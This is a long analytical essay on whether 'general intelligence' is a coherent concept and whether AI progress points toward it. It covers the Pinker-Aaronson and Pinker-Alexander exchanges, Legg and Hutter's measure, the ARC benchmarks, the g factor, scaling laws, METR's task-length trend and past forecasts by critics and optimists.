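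The last step is weak. Even if a strategy is good only for a certain goal, different goals don't necessarily need different mechanisms. Similarly, a computer program is right or wrong only for a certain task, but one computer can run all such programs. A basketball coach who moves from a college team to a professional one can read the new rules and change the strategy, and a person who knows the video game Frostbite can switch to trying for the lowest score. This ability to work out what to do when the goal or the rules change is much of what people mean by general intelligence, and Pinker's definition allows for it. He has a good argument against a machine that is perfect at everything, but AGI usually means a more modest system, one with the full range of human abilities.

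Pinker also asked why anyone would want that. The best driving system does not have to be a good babysitter, so he expected engineers to build the best driver, the best translator and the best dishwasher-emptier separately. This expectation has proved partly wrong, since a version of the general-purpose Gemini did better at the 2025 mathematical olympiad than DeepMind's specialised systems had a year earlier. Skills such as following an argument are useful in many subjects, so training a model on many subjects together can improve its performance in each. In robotics, however, Physical Intelligence trained specialised versions of its model for tasks like making espresso.

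### The sped-up Einstein

Aaronson conceded that he had no principled definition of general intelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. The timing is about right, since Einstein took roughly ten years between the two theories, and a thousandth of that is less than four days.

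If the mind is a kind of computation, such an AI is possible in principle, because a computer could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson then imagined adding sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, all working with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought they would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. If most people would call that superintelligence, the concept is coherent, and whether anyone will build it is purely an engineering question.

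Pinker replied that Einstein was brilliant only at certain things. In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and a faster Einstein would just have given this advice sooner. Pinker also argued that speed helps little in a search through possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover only about ten more bits in the same time, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Finally, he pointed out that particle accelerators and clinical trials are limited by the speed of physical processes, however fast the scientists think.

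Aaronson answered the point about search in the comments below the exchange, saying that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding promising theories as well as the extra speed. This is a good answer because the real Einstein did not search through every possible theory either. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, but the need for experiments would limit how fast an AI could make discoveries, not how general its intelligence could be. It would also matter much less in mathematics, which needs few experiments.

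*Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) also quotes Aaronson's remark that people today would seem to have superpowers to someone from a few centuries ago, because they can summon billions of others onto a handheld screen. Aaronson expected Pinker to say that AI would be one more such tool. The blog post accepts intellectual superpowers as a coherent idea but echoes Pinker's discomfort with definitions that leave out the mechanism.

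### Legg and Hutter's measure

Pinker wrote that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would ideally consist of. But Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had published such a model in 2007. They had also collected about 70 definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed, according to Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Legg and Hutter summed up what the definitions had in common as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is almost the same as Pinker's definition, except that "a goal in an environment" has become plural. They then turned it into a formula:

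Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.
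- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence.

The formula gives every agent a single score, yet it is compatible with nearly everything in Pinker's argument. Goals come from outside the agent, because each environment sets its own rewards. Omniscience is out of reach, because the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, would need unlimited computation.

That number depends on the programming language used to measure the programs' length. The table shows an invented example with only three environments and unrealistically short programs.

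| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a signal | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Alternate two signals | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Find the way through a maze | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.119 | 0.107 |

Agent A comes out ahead because it is good at the simplest task. In another language, repeating a signal might take 5 bits and alternating signals might take 3. B would then come out ahead, with a total of 0.135 to A's 0.054, although neither agent had changed.

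Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that this problem is serious, and called the measure "entirely subjective". They also proved that no agent can do better than another in some computable environments without doing worse in others. However foolish an agent is, some possible environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. Pinker is therefore right that no system is simply better than another if all conceivable goals and environments count.

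Most of those environments are only theoretical, though. In the real world, objects persist, causes come before effects, and the same few laws of physics apply everywhere, so a method that works for one problem often works for others. General intelligence can still mean success at a wide range of tasks in this world, but someone has to choose which tasks to include.

### Choosing the tasks

OpenAI's charter selects tasks by their economic value, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly required systems that could earn about $100 billion in profits. Brock objects that such definitions measure demand. A translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers the price of her work, and a company could earn $100 billion from a product that nobody would call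 intelligent. The charter's definition is still easier to test than most because it specifies a comparison group and a kind of task.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. A system rates higher if the new tasks differ more from what it has met before, and lower if it needs more built-in knowledge or practice. If a person and a network reach the same score at Frostbite but the network needs hundreds of times as much practice, they are equally skilled, but by this definition the person is much more intelligent over games of this sort.

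Chollet defined intelligence relative to a range of tasks, so he agreed with Pinker that no intelligence is universal. He chose tasks that people can do with the basic knowledge children acquire early, such as what an object is and how to count.

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is the source of the coloured-grid puzzles that Mitchell's group adapted. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines, some of which enclose empty squares, and in the second grid those squares are yellow. The solver has to notice this and colour the enclosed squares of a new grid yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old ones should not help much.

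The organisers have since published two more versions. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, but its rules often combine several steps or depend on context. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. A system's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people.

| Version | People | AI systems |
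|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average on the public evaluation puzzles | GPT-4o, 2024: 5%; o3, December 2024: 87.5%; Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026: 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 60% on average, and at least two people solved every puzzle | o3, 2025: about 3%; Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026: 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | People can complete every game | Leading models at its launch: below 1% |

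All these results predate GPT-6, and scores on the second version rose from 3 to 85 percent in about a year, so the low scores on the third may not have lasted.

High scores on ARC are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense than they look, because his definition counts practice against a system and the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't account for it. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and o3's best result took 172 times as much computation as an attempt that scored 75.7 percent. But the scores of the people who took the test weren't adjusted for their lifetime of experience with shapes and objects either.

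Each new version used tasks that people still found easy and machines found hard. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent such tasks any more. Researchers can test this definition, but a system could outperform people at every kind of paid work and still fail to meet it because of one odd weakness, like the failure of superhuman Go programs to detect a ring of stones.

### The letters of 2026

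Pinker's argument came up again in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could wipe out humanity, but one of Pinker's arguments was about intelligence itself.

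Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, to smart humans, and finally to an omniscient machine. Pinker thought any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

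Alexander replied in October that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever philosophers think of it. He expected GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and some later model to be more intelligent than people. He said his argument required nothing more complicated.

In November, Pinker answered with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on topics including intelligence, consciousness and altruism. In Robbins's parody of the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Rand asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?" and gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir.

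GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything people use them for. If one system does at least as well as another on every task in a range, and better on some, it ranks higher however anyone weights the tasks. Alexander therefore needs no theory of intelligence to rank these two models, and Pinker's point that goals differ does not affect the ranking.

Comparing AI with people is harder. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI, unlike familiar minds, is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. The ranking again depends on how much weight each ability gets. Claude supplied steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that were beyond the mathematician working with it, yet AI agents are still worse than a new employee at getting permanently better at a job. There may be no particular day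 when AI becomes more intelligent than people, even if it eventually overtakes them at everything.

### Ranks and amounts

Brock objects instead that nobody has shown that intelligence is a quantity. He relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts add up, as lengths do. Two one-metre sticks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre stick, but IQs do not add up this way. An IQ score indicates how far someone is from the average of a reference group. The scale has no true zero, so a person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of one who scores 70.

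Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones can scratch which others. The scale puts minerals in the right order but doesn't measure how much harder one is than another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

This is a strong objection to some claims about AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, which makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts. But Alexander's claim about GPT-6 and GPT-3 requires only that intelligence can be ranked, just as a mineralogist can be certain that diamond is harder than topaz without knowing by how much.

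### The general factor

Alexander then argued that intelligence is more than a convenient word, because different mental abilities tend to go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who scored high on one mental test tended to score high on others. Researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method that grew out of this work, to look for a small number of hidden variables that could explain such correlations. One variable, known as *g*, accounts for a large share of the differences between people's test scores.

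Pinker accepts *g* but denies that it is a mechanism. He thinks it combines many things that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals. He compares it with horsepower, which is a meaningful number but does not explain how a car moves. The comparison also supports Alexander's case, since a buyer can use horsepower to compare two cars without knowing how their engines work.

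Alexander cites animal research to show that *g* is not unique to humans. Simon Reader and two colleagues collected published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning and similar behaviour in 62 primate species, and found in 2011 that species that did more of one usually did more of the others. Alexander also cites a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues, which covered 36 species, including birds. But that study used only two tests, both of self-control. In one, animals had to reach around a transparent tube to get food instead of bumping into it. The study shows that species differ in self-control, but results from two such similar tests are weak evidence of a general ability.

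The evidence is weaker for individuals of the same species. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tests. The average correlation was 0.185, so an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in scores on another.

Language models show a much stronger pattern. Alexander says the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in these skills. Benchmark scores mostly support this. In 2023, David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models on a public leaderboard, along with a smaller set, and found that a single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation. But many of those models were fine-tuned copies of a few originals, so they were not 1,232 independent cases.

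Other analyses found more than one factor. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, also in 2023, compared 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors fitted the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension, and basic language modelling. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found one large component that reflected general capability. A second component mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were better at working as agents, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their general capability would suggest.

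Because benchmark scores share a common factor, a new model that does well on a few benchmarks will probably do well on others it hasn't been tested on yet. This correlation is evidence against the view that every goal needs a separate intelligence, since there would be no reason for separate intelligences to improve together.

A general factor in test scores does not prove that there is one underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that unrelated skills can produce such a factor. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 25 skills, half of what each one uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. All the tests will therefore correlate with one another, even though no skill is general.

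In AI there is also an outside cause. Newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training than older ones, so all their scores rise together, just as children's height and vocabulary, in Marcus's example, both increase with age. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6 is therefore almost certain to produce a strong common factor. A harder test would be whether, among models given the same amount of computation, those better at translation were still better at mathematics.

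Factor analysis also cannot reveal anything about abilities that the benchmarks leave out. Admitting ignorance is one ability that does not follow the general pattern, since the tiny LFM3-1.7B does it far more reliably than GPT-6.2 Astra. Few benchmarks test whether a system gets better at a job over several months, so a model could lead on the common factor and still improve little on the job.

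## Whether past progress supports a forecast of general intelligence

Language models have improved so much since GPT-3 that many people expect more progress of the same kind to produce general intelligence. They rely mainly on trends that have lasted for years. Optimists and sceptics have also been making predictions since the 2010s, many of them for dates that have now passed.

### Scaling laws

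A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's loss to its size, its training data or the computation used in training. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with between a few hundred and 1.5 billion parameters (weights and biases). When data and computation were plentiful, the loss closely followed

L = (c/N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076) = 0.84, a cut of about 16 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts 16 percent of what remains, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

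A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Cutting the loss by 16 percent, from 2.5 to 2.1, raises the typical value of p from 8 to 12 percent.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers who had ten times more computation to make the network 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was bad advice. After training more than 400 models, they recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2, and fitted a new formula:

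L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice with Chinchilla, which used about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, limited text added 0.25 to Gopher's loss and limited size added 0.05. The corresponding figures for Chinchilla were 0.16 and 0.08, so its predicted loss was lower. Chinchilla answered about 68 percent of the questions correctly on a broad set of exams, compared with 60 percent for Gopher.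 The formula's constants are uncertain, since researchers who refitted it in 2024 got noticeably different ones.

### Why a forecast of loss is not a forecast of ability

The loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower it by reasoning better or by predicting names and punctuation better, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. Marcus made this objection in Nautilus in 2022, arguing that predicting words is a poor measure of comprehension. He added that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding.

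A small, smooth drop in a model's prediction loss can also produce an abrupt gain in ability on tasks with many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi, because errors build up. Raising accuracy from 90 to 99 percent per step raises success on 20-step problems from 12 to 82 percent.

OpenAI did forecast one ability. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 describes how researchers predicted the model's loss from networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its success on a set of programming problems from networks trained with at most a thousandth. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Researchers can make this kind of forecast only for an ability they can already measure in smaller models. Nobody has a curve relating general intelligence to computation, or knows what loss would correspond to it. The formulas behind these forecasts also leave out reinforcement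 learning, which produced much of the recent progress in reasoning.

### GPT-3's errors and a bet about pictures

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published similar errors by its successor in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They chose prompts they expected to be difficult and dropped the ones that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly, so their examples showed that such errors existed but not how common they were.

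Scott Alexander tried many of the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in 2022. He reported in *My Bet* that it got right between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and, by his own marking, four and a half of six that the earlier GPT-3 had failed.

| Situation in the prompt | First answer | Newer GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | Five trophies | Three trophies |
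| Cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste |
| A dining table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table |
| A lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, but may have to apologise |

The examples were public, so OpenAI might have fixed them one at a time. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) raised this suspicion after a question that had produced various kinds of nonsense began to get the same sensible reply every time. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own and found no sign of such fixes. But he was probably wrong to credit size with the improvement in his title. The newer version was probably no larger than the original, and OpenAI had trained it further on answers written by people.

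Alexander's formal bet concerned image generation rather than Marcus and Davis's list. A commenter called Vitor doubted that image generators could combine objects as instructed without a real model of the world. The two bet $100 on five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got at least three of the five scenes right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

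| Date | Model | Scenes right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3, by Alexander's count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander admits that he had announced victory in September 2022, when he counted three correct scenes but professional data labellers counted one. He was right about the result but much too optimistic about the speed, since he had first expected such problems to disappear within months. Vitor also reminded him that in 2020 he had wrongly expected models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022.

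In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that image models had mastered the general skill. He asked GPT-4o for an image of a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### What Pinker predicted

In 2022, Pinker asked whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, and answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. He was wrong about most of those blunders. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, because it was not built to express intentions. ChatGPT came out five months later, and people soon used it for all three.

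Pinker gave another example in a 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* He had asked ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and it replied that the question did not specify this. Pinker said this was because no text in its training data stated the answer explicitly. Later models answer such questions easily, so this was not a lasting obstacle.

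In his 2026 letter, Alexander cited the same interview as evidence that Pinker kept expecting AI to stop improving. He quoted the words "I doubt it will improve exponentially" but left out the rest of the sentence, "but it will improve". He also suggested that Pinker expected later models to keep failing at the trophy problem. But by Alexander's own test, a version of GPT-3 had solved it before Pinker made his prediction.

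Pinker also told the Gazette that human feedback would make blunders rarer but not eliminate them, and that AI would probably always be better than people at some things and not at others. Both statements still fit the models of 2026.

### Marcus's wall

In his March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus made a more cautious claim than the title suggests, that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". He cited research in which larger models improved little at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also described a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon for each play, in which a program of hand-written rules beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

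If the prediction of a wall meant that deep learning would soon stop improving at reasoning, it was badly wrong. The narrower claim that larger networks and more text would not be enough by themselves is easier to defend, because later gains in reasoning depended heavily on reinforcement learning and tools. But developers also trained those reasoning models by gradient descent, so deep learning had not hit a wall.

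In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus went through his essay from two years earlier claim by claim and marked nearly all of it as still true or undecided. He would have softened the essay's title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them.

### Whether the critics moved the goalposts

When models pass a test and a critic replaces it with a harder one, the critic may be improving the test or avoiding defeat. The critic's statements from before the result help to show which. In June 2022, Marcus wrote that the question was whether the general kind of failure would recur, whatever happened to specific prompts. Pinker wrote the same month that the examples were scientific probes, which researchers should keep improving, rather than a single benchmark on which the critics' case depended.

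Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected Marcus to win. They therefore largely agreed that the old errors would go away and people would find new ones, but they disagreed about what this would show about the models.

In 2020, Marcus took GPT-2's failures as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. Networks of much the same kind later overcame most of those failures, which undermined his conclusion and left it in need of other evidence.

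A count of errors on newly written problems would be more informative than another list of failures. Marcus has suggested something close to this, since he expects failures to be much harder to find once AGI exists. If an expert needs a few minutes to find a failure in 2025 and a week in 2028, the models will have become much more reliable, even though they still fail.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

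Hinton made his best-known prediction in 2016, when he said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Marcus quotes this in *Nautilus* but omits Hinton's next remark, that it might take ten years. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

After ten years, the advice to stop training radiologists has clearly proved wrong. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. On 50 difficult cases in Radiology's Last Exam, a test published that year, radiologists correctly diagnosed 83 percent and GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 30 percent.

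Deep learning does much better at some narrower jobs. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women compared the usual two radiologists per scan with a system in which AI selected the scans that needed a second reader. The AI system reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. In the final results, published in January 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group. So AI took over part of the work without a loss of safety, but radiologists still read the scans.

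Car companies made similar mistakes about dates. General Motors planned a driverless taxi service for 2019, and Ford planned one for 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis to be on the road the following year. All three dates passed without such a service.

The sceptics were wrong about driverless cars too. Marcus wrote in his 2022 Scientific American article, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, that companies had publicised driverless cars and never delivered them. He still saw no commercial rollout in his 2024 report card. But Waymo had been carrying paying passengers without a driver in the Phoenix area since 2020, and by April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, though only in a few cities.

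In both cases, a system that worked most of the time arrived years before one reliable enough to use on its own. A forecast based on demonstrations or benchmark scores can easily leave out that delay.

### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the trend that optimists now cite most. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, let the model attempt them, and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

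The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
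| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three months from 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

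Even forecasters who follow the trend closely have misjudged it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached half that, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

The extrapolation argument goes like this:

1. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled at fairly regular intervals for years.
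2. The trend will continue.
3. A system that can complete tasks lasting months or years can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.
4. Therefore general intelligence is probably only a few years away.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times a working week, so reaching it takes between five and six more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in the summer of 2028, and at seven months, in early 2030.

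AI might also speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

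The third step of the argument is the weakest, because METR's tasks differ from most work. They are mainly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a newcomer, not for someone who already knows the project. It also reports that time horizons grew similarly in other fields, though their lengths were very different.

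Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. By May it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models were improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly inadequate.

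*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with internal figures from two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's measurements were 33 and 41 times higher. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred those estimates from another index of capability, and employees sometimes ask for impossible things. But a gap this large is good evidence that the benchmark overstates how much ordinary work a model can do alone.

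Cotra points out that few tasks really take one person a year, because people can usually divide a long project into parts that take a few weeks. If AI agents could divide projects equally well, they might complete very long ones without a longer horizon, which would help the optimists' case. She doubts this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project.

### Whether the curve will flatten

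The main objection to the second step is that exponential growth always ends. An epidemic grows exponentially until few people are left to infect, then slows, tracing an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts this but replies that nobody knows where the AI curve will flatten. Forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would soon level off, and it kept growing. In early 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted a flattening curve to METR's data, and the next AI model's result was well above the curve.

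The data cannot show whether progress will level off, because the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential. METR notes that small changes in the measurements would greatly change the ceiling of a fitted sigmoid. This is a strong reason not to be sure that AI will stop just short of human ability, but it gives no reason to think that the ceiling is above human ability.

Alexander suggests using Lindy's law in cases of real ignorance. It says that a process will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. In one version, a trend that has lasted T months has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t. METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete began with GPT-2 about 94 months ago, so its chance of lasting another 20 months is 94/114, or 82 percent. Counting from 2024, when growth became faster, the chance is only about 64 percent, and the forecast that AI will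 complete tasks a working year long by 2028 depends on that faster growth.

If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion now would be followed in five years by one that costs more than $500 billion, so growth in spending will almost certainly slow before then. Better algorithms, or AI that does research, might make up for the slowdown, but the past trend does not show that they will.

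### What researchers expect now

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came out before the olympiad gold medals and the mathematical proofs of 2026. Also, a respondent who expected AGI to need one more important idea could have given the same answer as one who thought AGI impossible.

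Several leading researchers do expect it to need new ideas:

- LeCun thinks that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because text teaches them too little about how the physical world behaves. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models.
- Sutton, whose bitter lesson many people cite in favour of scaling, said in 2025 that language models imitate what people say and do not learn continually from the results of their own actions.
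- Sutskever said in his November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He still expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

Two founders of DeepMind expect AGI sooner. In October 2026, *The Free Press Journal* reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. In November, Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg's forecast has been unusually stable. In 2011, before deep networks won the ImageNet contest, he was already predicting human-level AI in about 2028. Both men have spent their careers trying to build it, so they have inside knowledge but also a reason to believe in it.

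In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly, do not confidently predict that progress will stall, and do not assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. Williams counts Pinker among these sceptics, who doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become far more capable than people at almost everything, and transform the world within a few years.

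One of Williams's reasons is that changes of that size and speed are extremely rare, so predicting one requires very strong evidence. He admits that no argument he knows of settles the matter, and that the strongest ones concern only how fast and how far AI will go. Similar caution has recently led to a poor forecast. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and models from two companies achieved one in July 2025.
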